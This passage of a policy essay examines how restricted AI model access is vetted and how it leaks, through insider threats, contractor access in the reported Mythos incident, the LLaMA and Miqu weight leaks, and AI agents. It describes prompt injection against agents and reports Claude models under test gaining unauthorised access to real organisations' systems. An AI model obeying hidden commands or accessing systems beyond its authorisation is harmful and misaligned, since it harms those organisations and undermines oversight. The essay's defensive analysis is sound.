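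Anthropic has shortened the chain for its restricted models by having organisations that use Claude through a cloud platform apply to it directly. Deutsche Bank had no such contact with the branch's customers.

The biggest difference is that AI developers have no equivalent of a bank's duty to report suspicious customers. A bank that suspects money laundering must report the customer to a national financial intelligence unit, which collects reports from many institutions. California and the European Union require some AI developers to report serious safety incidents, but a suspicious customer who leaves doesn't count as one. Unless the developer chooses to warn its competitors, that customer can apply to another developer with a clean record, just as the Estonian branch replaced the correspondent that left it.

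The Danske case is a fair test of how much a reporting duty would help. The branch reported far too few of its roughly 10,000 non-resident customers, only 653. But Estonia's intelligence unit asked the branch for information on 1,007 of them, so it must have learned of at least 354 without a report from the branch. A shared unit can learn about a customer from other sources even if the institution that profits from the customer doesn't report them.

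The unit's questions still didn't stop the business. With a similar body for AI, developers might report every unusual security researcher to protect themselves, and a freelancer whom one company wrongly suspected could then lose access everywhere without learning why. Banks already tend to turn risky customers away instead of looking into them. According to ICIJ, banks in the follow-up study preferred to accept or reject companies with high terrorism or secrecy risks without further checks. FATF (2025) has since changed its standards to promote financial inclusion. A reporting system for AI would need to let people see and challenge what a developer had said about them, at least after any investigation had ended.

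## Approved insiders who later do harm

Banks have to keep watching customers after checking them, because a customer who was honest when the account opened may not stay honest. The same is true of anyone with approved access. Some insiders, meaning people who misuse such access, are hostile from the start, some turn hostile later, and some are only careless. A background check might expose someone who is already hostile, but it can't find a motive in someone who hasn't turned hostile yet or who is only careless.

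### When American spies began to spy

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences in that period. The study comes from PERSEREC, the research centre that also measured how much references reveal. It relies on published accounts, so it leaves out spies who were never caught.

| Clearance when the spying began | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | Total |
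|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held one | 51 | 50 | 37 | 138 |
| Held none | 12 | 21 | 29 | 62 |
| Unknown | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 |

About two thirds held a clearance when they began, so the government had already approved them. Many of the 62 people without a clearance also depended on approved access: 21 had an accomplice with access to secrets, ten relied on what they remembered from earlier jobs, and two had put documents aside before losing their access. Ending those last 12 people's access had not taken away the knowledge or documents they already had.

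Not all 138 turned after getting their clearances. Cuban intelligence recruited Kendall Myers in the late 1970s and told him to look for a Washington job with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst in 1985, and he and his wife spied for Cuba for about 30 years. Herbig's list of people who had no clearance when they began spying includes Myers's wife but not Myers.

Harold Nicholson seems to have turned much later. He joined the CIA in the 1980s, rose to a job training its new officers, and began selling secrets to Russia in 1994. He blamed a costly divorce. Benjamin Bishop, a military contractor with a top-secret clearance, was 59 when he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a conference. They began an affair, and he gave her classified information. He had to report foreign contacts, and he reported her under a masculine version of her name. His lawyer said he had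 acted out of love and had not intended to harm the United States.

A third of the 209 had trouble with debt before they began spying, and about a tenth had marital problems. These figures are of limited use for spotting spies because the study has no comparison group of loyal employees, many of whom also have debts and unhappy marriages.

Carelessness by approved insiders is harder to count. The Acme Reporting Company had government approval to handle secrets and transcribed secret testimony for the government. In 1985, a messenger there named Randy Jeffries took some of the transcripts. He had no clearance, but his job included tearing such papers into four and putting them in a dumpster in an alley. Acme had lied to auditors about its procedures. An AI developer that accepts a customer's attestation about its own security controls could be misled in the same way.

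### Lessons from other organisations' mistakes

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from many kinds of organisation to help nuclear sites avoid them. The table gives seven of its lessons.

| Do not assume that | What happened |
|---|---|
| Insider threats are other organisations' problem | India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, rejected advice to move her Sikh bodyguards further away after a crackdown on Sikh separatists. Two of them killed her in 1984, one of them a personal favourite. |
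| Background checks solve the problem | Leonid Smirnov, a trusted employee of many years, stole 1.5 kg of weapons-usable uranium from a Russian plant in 1992. |
| Someone will act on warning signs | Nidal Hasan, an American army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009 after years of openly defending suicide bombers. |
| Insiders always act alone | A group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility tried to steal 18.5 kg of enriched uranium in 1998. |
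| One good safeguard is enough | Researchers studied 120 types of tamper-evident seal and found ways to defeat all of them without detection. |
| Good equipment makes up for poor habits | In 2012, three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, reached a uranium store in Tennessee because guards had stopped checking the alarms. |
| Insiders don't understand the security system | Robert Hanssen, who spied for Russia inside the FBI, searched its database for his own name to see whether anyone was investigating him. |

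Hasan's case is the most relevant to vouching. He performed very poorly, yet all his official evaluations were positive. The army was short of officers of his rank, and starting proceedings against him would have taken a lot of work. He was also about to transfer to Fort Hood, so his superiors could get rid of the problem by saying nothing. Soldiers call this "packaged for export". An FBI-led task force in San Diego had found emails between Hasan and a suspected terrorist and wanted an investigation. But its counterpart in Washington, which had jurisdiction, only reviewed the evaluations and decided that the emails were part of a research project. A security firm could just as easily give a troublesome employee a warm reference to speed up their departure.

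People can also do harm without being hostile or careless. In 2004, thieves took hostage the families of two managers at the Northern Bank in Belfast and forced the managers to open the vault together, which got around a rule against opening it alone. Prosecutors later charged one manager with taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him.

Bunn and Sagan deliberately chose failures, so their cases can't show how often the same habits do no damage. I also question how much the Gandhi case proves about personnel checks. Reassigning every Sikh guard might have saved her, but it would have meant treating many loyal guards as suspects because of their religion.

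### Bruce Ivins and the unread medical records

In September and October 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax to American journalists and politicians. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center, 22 people became infected and five died. The Justice Department concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so he was never tried.

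A federal judge then authorised a panel, made up mostly of psychiatrists, to review the case and Ivins's sealed medical records. According to CBS News, the records went back to 1978, two years before the laboratory hired him. The Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) reports that the panel found the FBI's case persuasive and thought his history of mental problems should have disqualified him from working with dangerous germs. Ivins had told mental-health professionals about break-ins he had committed.

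The panel concluded that this information was "readily available in the medical record" if anyone had pursued it, according to Good Morning America. The Washington Times (2011) reports that the panel wanted security clearances to require consent to release medical records, and wanted investigators to learn to recognise warning signs. One panel member was struck by how well Ivins could "wall off" parts of his life, which may help explain why colleagues missed the danger.

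Ivins's guilt is still in dispute. A month before the panel reported, a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the investigation, and the panel already had reason to think Ivins was a murderer when it judged him.

Even if Ivins was innocent, the vetting failed, because the laboratory gave him access to anthrax without learning about a history that the panel considered disqualifying. But under the proposed remedy, scientists who expect an employer to read their medical records may avoid treatment. Very few people with mental-health problems will ever attack anyone, so a rule that excluded them all would mostly exclude harmless people.

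### Jack Teixeira and the supervisors who kept quiet

Investigators failed to look for the warning signs about Ivins, whereas Jack Teixeira's supervisors saw warning signs about him and didn't pass them on. Teixeira, a 21-year-old member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared top-secret documents, including intelligence about the war in Ukraine, with other users of the chat service Discord. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, and a judge later sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

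An Air Force investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew about the leaks, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). But they knew he was looking for intelligence, and The Independent reports that between July 2022 and January 2023 they saw him do things they should have reported. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Report Faults Lax Security Culture in Unit of Airman* quotes the investigators' finding that some people in the unit knew of as many as four incidents. A smaller group knew more and deliberately withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact. According to Task & Purpose, three people understood they had a duty to report him and chose not to.

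The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. It also removed the commander of Teixeira's wing and gave his intelligence group's work to other units, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak* (2023).

People are often reluctant to report a colleague. Herbig describes a 1994 survey that asked Americans what someone should do after seeing a colleague break security rules. Half favoured reporting it immediately, and half favoured talking to the colleague first. In later focus groups, people said they would report behaviour that was serious and clearly related to security, such as keeping secret papers at home. But Teixeira's supervisors had seen behaviour that was clearly related to security, so what people say they would do may be a poor guide to what they will do.

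Vouching makes this reluctance worse. A manager who reports someone they recommended has to admit a possible mistake, and may lose a friend or a useful employee. The manager may also find the warning signs harder to believe. Bunn and Sagan warn of a "halo effect", in which people assume a colleague they like is also trustworthy.

Punishing administrators for every bad recommendation could discourage them from reporting misuse by people they vouched for. Suppose an administrator suspects such a person, and there is a 20% chance that someone else will discover the misuse. If the penalty is the same either way, the administrator is certain to receive it after reporting but has only a 20% chance of receiving it after keeping quiet. An administrator who cared only about the penalty would keep quiet unless the penalty for silence was more than five times the penalty for reporting. A developer that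 wants warnings should therefore be lenient with administrators who promptly report their own mistakes.

### Why most alarms are false

Bunn and Sagan cite a study of insiders who sabotaged computer systems, which found that supervisors or colleagues had been worried about 97% of them beforehand. The figure leaves out how many people cause similar worry and never sabotage anything, so it is not a strong argument for acting on every worry.

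Harmful insiders are rare, so even a fairly accurate test for them can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose a programme has 10,000 users, ten of whom are harmful, and a test catches 90% of the harmful users but wrongly flags 5% of the others. It will flag nine harmful users and about 500 harmless ones. If the developer removed everyone the test flagged, it would remove about 55 harmless users for each harmful one.

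The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, gave a similar example in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It imagined 10,000 employees, including ten spies. A lie-detector test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 loyal employees. A test adjusted to flag only about 40 loyal employees would catch two spies.

These tests can still help decide whom to look at more closely. In the example with 10,000 users, suppose the developer gives the 509 flagged people a second test that is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently. The second test would flag about eight harmful people and 25 harmless ones, so about a quarter of the people flagged twice would be harmful. A human reviewer could reasonably look into 33 cases. The second test would help much less if it relied on the same evidence as the first, because the same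 harmless people would tend to look suspicious again.

Too many false alarms also make reviewers careless. Before the protesters broke into the Tennessee site, a new detection system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one. The cameras that guards needed to check alarms had been broken for months. When the guards heard hammering on the wall of the uranium store before dawn, they assumed it was construction work.

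### Continuous vetting

The US government used to recheck people with clearances every five or ten years, depending on the level. Under continuous vetting, software regularly searches criminal, financial and other records and sends an alert when something new appears. The Defense Department had enrolled all its clearance holders by October 2021, and the government later began extending the system to people in less sensitive positions of trust.

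Some evidence suggests that continuous vetting finds problems sooner than periodic reviews do. The agency that runs it has publicised cases in which an alert revealed a serious matter years before the person's next review. PERSEREC's earlier research also gives it some support, since extra interviews revealed very little about people whose records looked clean. But nobody seems to have published a good test of how many spies it catches, or how many of its alerts concern people who are no danger.

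Continuous vetting would probably be most useful against people whose troubles leave a public record, such as the many spies in Herbig's study who had debts. It is much less likely to catch someone like Teixeira. After the Defense Department had finished enrolling its staff, his supervisors saw him reading intelligence reports he didn't need for his job, but that kind of violation doesn't appear in court or bank records.

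Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If a monthly check wrongly flags 5% of harmless people, and its mistakes are independent, 46% of harmless people will be flagged at least once within a year. In practice, the same people would probably be flagged repeatedly, so fewer would be affected, but some would be under almost constant suspicion.

Lie-detector tests have had mixed results in rechecking insiders. Nicholson failed one in October 1995, about 16 months after he started selling secrets, and the resulting investigation led to his arrest the next year. Aldrich Ames, another CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed his.

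An AI developer can check on approved users more directly by looking at how they use a hosted model. A sudden change in a penetration tester's requests is better evidence of possible misuse than a missed credit-card payment. However, the developer still has to work out whether the tester has turned hostile or has a new client.

### Linwei Ding and other cases at AI companies

The best-documented insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that, according to prosecutors, his thefts began three years later, while a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. If so, no check when he was hired could have found the motive.

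According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networks and software that Google uses to train and run large AI models. By early 2023 he was also setting up his own company in China, and he told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors alleged in their original indictment that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was in China, making it look as though he was at work.

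A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, although the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

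Ding could have received up to ten years for each theft count. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that he got one day less than a year in prison and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

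The trial also showed how hard it is to establish intent. Ding's lawyers argued that there was no evidence he meant to use the documents for his start-up or for China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The judge and jury had his files, his statements to investors and 11 days of trial, and they still disagreed about whether he knew he was helping the Chinese state. A developer deciding whether to approve a stranger has far less evidence than they did.

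Other cases involve only an accusation or an arrest, neither of which proves wrongdoing. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential material about its chatbot before leaving for OpenAI. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions an Nvidia employee whom Taiwanese prosecutors detained in an investigation into chip smuggling.

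### Copying the weights or misusing a hosted model

Although Ding took documents about Google's computing systems, not a model's weights, his case shows why a record of copying may not be enough. Google detected and reported what he had done, but, as The Next Web points out, the material was still gone.

Edward Snowden's leaks had a similar effect on a much larger scale. Snowden, a contractor at the US National Security Agency, gave thousands of secret documents to newspapers in 2013, which were still publishing material from them in 2015. The agency could stop him from taking more but couldn't get the documents back.

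Suppose a developer has a 10% chance each day of noticing an insider's misuse. An insider who misuses a hosted model every day has only about a 4% chance of going unnoticed for 30 days, and the developer can cut off access as soon as it notices. An insider who copies the weights in one day has a 90% chance of going unnoticed that day, and can then use the model for years.

Copying weights may be easier to notice than copying 2,000 pages of documents, because the files are far larger. A trillion weights take up about a terabyte at one byte each. An alarm would still be useful only if it stopped the transfer before it finished.

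Misuse of a hosted model and theft of its weights also come from different people. A customer's employee who uses the model through a trusted-access programme can misuse it but has no access to the weights, while some of the developer's own staff need that access for their work. Vetting customers carefully therefore doesn't stop a trusted engineer from copying the weights.

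## How approved access reaches unapproved people

An engineer who copies a model's weights abuses an approval, but access can also reach the wrong people when the gatekeeper was right about everyone it admitted. In onward sharing, an approved party passes access, knowingly or not, to someone the gatekeeper didn't approve. For example, a security tester might lend a login to a contractor, even if the developer was right to trust the tester's firm and the firm was right to trust the tester.

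Stricter vetting does little to stop approved people from sharing their access. It can keep out people who want to do harm, but many people who share access only want to finish a job or show a friend something new.

### Five ways access travels

| Route | What happens | What the gatekeeper is likely to see |
|---|---|---|
| Lending | An approved user lets someone else use their login | One user's activity, with two people behind it |
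| Resale | A customer charges other people for access | One customer with heavy or oddly varied use |
| Building it into a product | A company puts the model inside something its own customers use | The company's requests, with its customers' requests mixed in |
| Contractor access | An outside firm gets access for one job, and someone there uses it for another | A genuine account at a known firm |
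| Theft | Someone takes a login, an access key or the weights | A stolen login looks like its owner; stolen weights leave no later trace |

In the first three cases, the approved party chooses to share access, so a contract with penalties may deter them. The contract doesn't bind a thief, who never signed it. Contractor access is in between, because the contractor has accepted some terms but may have friends who haven't.

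The routes also differ in how many people they reach and how much they give each person. Someone who borrows a login gets all the access the lender had. A product might reach thousands of strangers but give each only a list of flaws in their own software, which could be much safer than one borrowed login.

### The Mythos incident

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it planned to give only a limited number of organisations access. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed source. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that screenshots and a live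 demonstration supported the source's account.

According to the Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, the group belonged to a Discord channel whose members hunt for information about unreleased AI models. One of them had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them for that work. The group combined this contractor access with leaked information to reach Mythos.

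Some of the leaked information came from a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that works for several AI developers. The attackers exploited a compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that Mercor used, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. The article also repeats an allegation that one of LiteLLM's suppliers provided fake security certifications. If so, other companies may have been relying on worthless certifications, though these don't explain how the attackers got in.

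Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no sign that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026) says Anthropic also confirmed the investigation to CBS News. Jungco, in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, noted that the full scope of the access was still unclear, and nobody had publicly identified the vendor. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published its conclusions.

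The group had had access for less than three weeks when Bloomberg published its report, since the announcement was also in April. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote on 23 April, in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that the group reportedly still had access at that point. The date it ended does not seem to be public.

Bloomberg's source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not cause havoc, and that to avoid detection its members had given Mythos no cybersecurity tasks and had instead asked it for things like simple websites. Curious hobbyists might do this, but a patient attacker might begin the same way, and the source had an obvious reason to make the group look harmless. Anthropic could compare this account with its logs, but outsiders can't.

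The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. Anthropic's reported comments addressed only Mythos. If the claim is true, the weakness was in how Anthropic gave contractors access to models in general, and the special precautions around Mythos had not fixed it.

### Which link failed

The chain failed at a contractor who evaluated models, not at one of the partners Anthropic had chosen for Project Glasswing. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We’re investigating'* describes this person as having permission to evaluate Anthropic's models on behalf of a third-party company. Stricter vetting of partners such as Apple or JPMorgan Chase would not have helped, because Anthropic would have learned nothing about this contractor from it.

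The leak came from outside Anthropic's partner companies, so it would probably have happened even if Anthropic had chosen only five partners instead of about 40. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people across those companies probably had access. His argument is sound for large groups in general, but it probably doesn't explain this leak.

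Vetting the contractor's firm more strictly would probably not have helped much either. A stricter check would have confirmed that the firm did evaluate AI models and that the worker did work for it. An investigator might have discovered the worker's interest in unreleased models, but that is hardly suspicious in someone whose job is testing them.

A bigger problem seems to be that the worker's permission to use some models also worked on Mythos, much as A. Q. Khan's clearance for less sensitive work got him into the plant at Almelo. If the worker had been approved for Mythos, the group would presumably not have needed leaked information to reach it. Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that "access controls are a policy, not an architecture". Varadarajan sells security products and may not know how Anthropic's systems work, but the distinction is useful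 because a rule that contractors may use only certain models is much weaker than software that blocks them from using any others.

Nobody seems to have noticed the group, either. Anthropic's statement that it was investigating "a report" suggests it learned of the access from journalists, though it may have known earlier. A system that looks for harmful requests has no reason to flag someone building a website. To catch the group, Anthropic would have had to check whether this account should have been using this model, which is easier than determining what a user intends.

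Tom's Hardware calls the other users the worker's colleagues, but the Bloomberg extract describes them as fellow members of the channel. If Bloomberg is right, they had no connection to any organisation that Anthropic had examined.

Anthropic then expanded the programme. On 2 June it offered Mythos to 150 more organisations, based in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The expansion was reasonable if a contractor was at fault, but it also meant that staff at many more organisations could share access.

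### Suspicions about China

Lindner also argued that if a random Discord group could get in, China already had. He was guessing from how easy the access looked and offered no other evidence. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that in June the White House suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos, and that this was part of why it had restricted the model. The report relied on one unnamed person and didn't identify the group or explain how it had got in. Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter when they discussed the restrictions. Nothing public connects this suspicion to the Discord group.

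SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier, lost its access days before the restrictions, when the White House ordered Anthropic to cut it off over alleged ties to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which cites Wired. The company had joined Glasswing as an approved partner that month. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials* reports that SK Telecom denied any connections to China, but its parent group has large business interests there and owned part of a Chinese state carrier until 2009.

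Business ties like these are evidence only that access could have been passed on. A gatekeeper that waits for proof that it was may get it only after the damage is done. But almost any large Asian manufacturer or carrier has some link to China, and a company can't easily prove that it will never pass something on.

The restrictions show how little a developer may know about the people behind its accounts. The government's order of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, officials exempted some trusted partners and their foreign employees, which let those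 organisations decide which of their own staff to trust.

The order could also have changed the legal risk of lending a login. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of cloud software as not being an export. Now it treated remote access to a model as an export, and a customer with employees in Canada sued. Under that interpretation, an American tester who let a foreign colleague use a restricted model might have broken export law as well as a contract. The government withdrew the controls at the end of June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

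### LLaMA and Miqu

Approved access had already leaked when developers shared models as files. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights. It offered the weights for non-commercial research and approved researchers case by case. About a week later, someone posted a copy online for anyone to download.

Nobody has publicly established who leaked Meta's model weights. The person had presumably been approved for access or got the files from someone who had. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies, but the smallest model was only about 13 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a memory stick. Within days, programmers had versions running on ordinary laptops. Meta kept giving the weights to approved researchers and argued that its approach still balanced openness with responsibility.

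The approval process had become almost pointless, since anyone Meta refused could download the same file. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley asked Meta in a letter how it had assessed the risk of a leak. The next month, Meta released the successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence.

The other leak came from a customer. In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French developer Mistral offered only as a hosted service. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old Mistral model. The copy was compressed, which makes a model somewhat less accurate, and it carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help trace a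 file. Mensch suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he didn't demand the model's removal.

The Miqu leak closely resembles the Mythos incident. In both cases, someone at an outside company had legitimate access, and enthusiasm seems a better explanation than malice. But Mistral couldn't recall the leaked file the way Anthropic could close an account. Even a perfect watermark would only have identified the leaker.

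Neither the LLaMA leak nor the Miqu leak is known to have caused a disaster, but both models were far weaker than the ones developers now restrict. The leaks are therefore good evidence of how well people protect files, but not of how much damage a leak could do today.

No comparable leak or theft of a leading restricted model's weights seems to have become public in 2025 or 2026. Developers have lost other information. Linwei Ding took documents about Google's computing systems, and the companies that Anthropic accused of distillation took Claude's answers. In October 2026, outside researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). They reached some sales, personnel and IT data. Anthropic said the researchers had not reached the weights and that it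 had detected some of their activity before they reported it.

The lack of public cases is encouraging, but it isn't strong evidence that no models have been stolen, because a thief would want to keep the theft secret and the developer might not notice it. One likely reason for the lack of cases is that Anthropic and OpenAI offer their restricted models as a hosted service, so a customer's employee has no model file to leak.

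### What the contracts allow

OpenAI lets a company in its cyber programme give access only to its own staff, and only to those who need it. The company may not share its approved credentials with outsiders. It also may not share or sell the capabilities unless OpenAI agrees in writing first. That rule covers a customer who keeps the login secret but runs other people's requests through it.

The government version is stricter and prohibits resale, proxying (relaying other people's requests), embedding the model in another product, and any use by third parties further down the chain. Without these limits, a government contractor might buy access for one agency's network and use it to serve commercial clients.

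OpenAI's customers are responsible for everything that happens under their credentials. If someone uses those credentials in breach of the terms and a third party is harmed, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs from the resulting claims, and the usual limit on the customer's liability doesn't apply. This is close to Christianson's condition for trust to become transitive, which is that each party underwrites the next. Like other penalties, this obligation matters little to a firm that could never pay, and it doesn't apply to government bodies that can't legally agree to it.

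A customer must also tell OpenAI immediately if it reasonably suspects unauthorised use. The unlimited liability could discourage such reports, because a company that reports a lent login may be supplying the evidence for a claim against itself.

Anthropic sorts uses by how close an approved organisation's customers get to the model. Basic approval covers security work on the organisation's own code, products and infrastructure. Work for anyone else needs separate approval for each service or product.

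| Use | What outside customers can do | Main new risk | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing | Staff lend or misuse their access | Covered by approval |
| Managed service | Receive a finished report or repaired code | The customer doesn't own what it wants tested | Open to applications |
| Constrained product | Start or configure a tool, but not direct the model or see its raw output | Many people set off tests with nobody at the approved firm involved | Not yet open |
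| Unconstrained product | Give the model instructions or read its answers as written | Customers get something close to the restricted model itself | Not yet open |

A managed service works much like OpenAI's partner programme, since the approved firm's staff run the model and decide what to send the client. But a report of security flaws can itself be dangerous. If a client falsely claims to own a competitor's network, the firm could hand over a guide to breaking into it without sharing a login.

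Constrained products remove the person who might have noticed an odd request. An analyst at a security firm may wonder why a small bakery wants a power company's software tested, but an automatic scanner will run the test unless somebody has programmed it to check for such requests. A design mistake would also affect every customer at once.

Customers of an unconstrained product can write the instructions and read the answers, so they can do most of what Anthropic's approved users can, subject to whatever filters the company adds. They could also collect the raw answers to train another model. Anthropic counts any customer-facing product that doesn't meet the narrower definition as unconstrained, so a company can't avoid the category just by calling its chatbot a scanner.

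To get a managed service approved, an administrator describes how it runs, who operates the model and what customers receive. The administrator also confirms six security commitments and names a company officer who signs off. But most of this is self-reported, and Anthropic cannot easily see whether an analyst pastes the model's raw output into an email to a client.

Rules like these would have made little difference to the Mythos incident. The contractor had probably already agreed to some restrictions, and the other members of the channel had not agreed to any.

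### Access through another company's platform

When OpenAI expanded its programme in April, it acknowledged that it sees less if customers reach its models through a third-party platform. If a tester uses one company's coding tool running on another company's cloud service, OpenAI may not know who the tester is or what the work is for. The platform may know both but may not pass the information on, in which case OpenAI has to judge the request without it.

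Anthropic lets some coding tools and other applications offer its two lower levels of restricted access, but not the top one. Users must still apply to Anthropic, which decides whether to loosen their safeguards. But the platform handles approved users' requests, so a dishonest or careless one could let unapproved people send requests under those users' names.

By default, Anthropic requires that people be able to review automated safety warnings, but Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models, doesn't support this yet. Anthropic therefore offers the programme there only to organisations already exempt from its data-retention rules. These organisations can also use the restricted models with zero data retention, so nobody keeps their requests for later inspection. Anthropic presumably exempted them because it trusts them, and some have good reasons to keep sensitive code out of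 anyone else's records. But if one of their employees lends out a login, Anthropic is less likely to find out than it would be with a customer it trusts less.

### When the borrower is a software agent

An approved tester can ask an AI agent to examine a client's network instead of typing each request. The agent may work for hours under the tester's credentials, start other agents to do parts of the job, and use other companies' tools. The agent is another link in the chain. The developer approved the firm, the firm chose the tester, and the tester passed the access on to the agent.

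Agents make it harder to notice when someone lends out an account. If an account is active for 20 hours a day and works on five projects at once, the developer has good reason to suspect that several people are using it. But that pattern is ordinary for one person running agents. Suppose a firm fills 75 seats and each user runs 20 agents. The developer sees 1,500 streams of activity under 75 names, and one borrowed login would be very hard to pick out.

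The agent may also take instructions from someone who isn't approved. Agents read web pages, emails and code written by strangers, and they sometimes follow commands hidden in that text, which is called prompt injection. An outsider whose command works gets some use of the restricted model without a login. Anthropic requires that customers of a managed service never prompt the model, but a customer may do so unintentionally if the agent treats a sentence in the customer's code as an instruction.

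An agent can also do things that nobody asked for. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models under test gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth incident in September. These models were not working under a customer's login, but an approved customer's agent could do the same.

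It is therefore unclear who counts as the user. OpenAI's contract makes the customer responsible for all activity under its credentials. This is a good rule for assigning liability because it gives companies a reason to supervise their agents and stops them from blaming the software. But treating the customer as the user misdescribes what happened if a stranger's hidden command caused the attack while the tester was asleep.

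A developer could instead define the user as whoever wrote the instruction the agent is following. This fits the purpose of vetting, because when the agent follows a stranger's instruction, the stranger's intentions matter, and the developer has checked only the tester's. But this definition is much harder to apply, because an agent's next step may depend on the tester's request, a client's document and another agent's summary, and often nobody can tell which of them caused it.

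A developer could also give each agent its own identity, tied to the person who started it. The developer could then tell the tester's own requests from those of the tester's 20 agents, and stop one agent without locking out the whole firm. An identity wouldn't make the agent trustworthy, because nobody has vetted it and its good behaviour on earlier jobs is weak evidence of what it will do after reading a hostile web page. It also wouldn't help much if the agent passed a task to an agent at another company, because the developer's records might attribute the second agent's work to the first.

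## Designs that limit the damage

Some harmful people will get past any check, and some honest people will lend out their access. A gatekeeper can still limit the harm from one bad approval by shortening the chain, giving vouchers a stake in how the people they vouch for behave, issuing logins that are hard to copy and expire soon, keeping records of use, and withdrawing access quickly.

### Shorter chains

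A gatekeeper can forbid the people it admits from vouching for anyone else, or let them do so only once. In the 781-member tree described earlier, one bad member at the first level accounts for 156 people, including themselves. If only first-level members may admit others, that number falls to 6.

The tree also shrinks to 31 members, so the bad member's branch still makes up about a fifth of it. To get back to 781 members without adding levels, the root would have to choose 130 people itself instead of five. One bad first-level member's branch would then be less than 1% of the total. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the root doing more of its own checking. If a gatekeeper limits depth without hiring more reviewers, the main effect will be a smaller programme.

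AI programmes already have short chains, because administrators can give people seats, but those people can't give seats to others. Anthropic allows the fewest users where access is most dangerous, with up to 25 at its top tier and 75 at its penetration-testing tier, including administrators. Defense Access, the lowest tier, has no default limit. On Anthropic's Team plan, it covers every user in the organisation, including people who never do security work.

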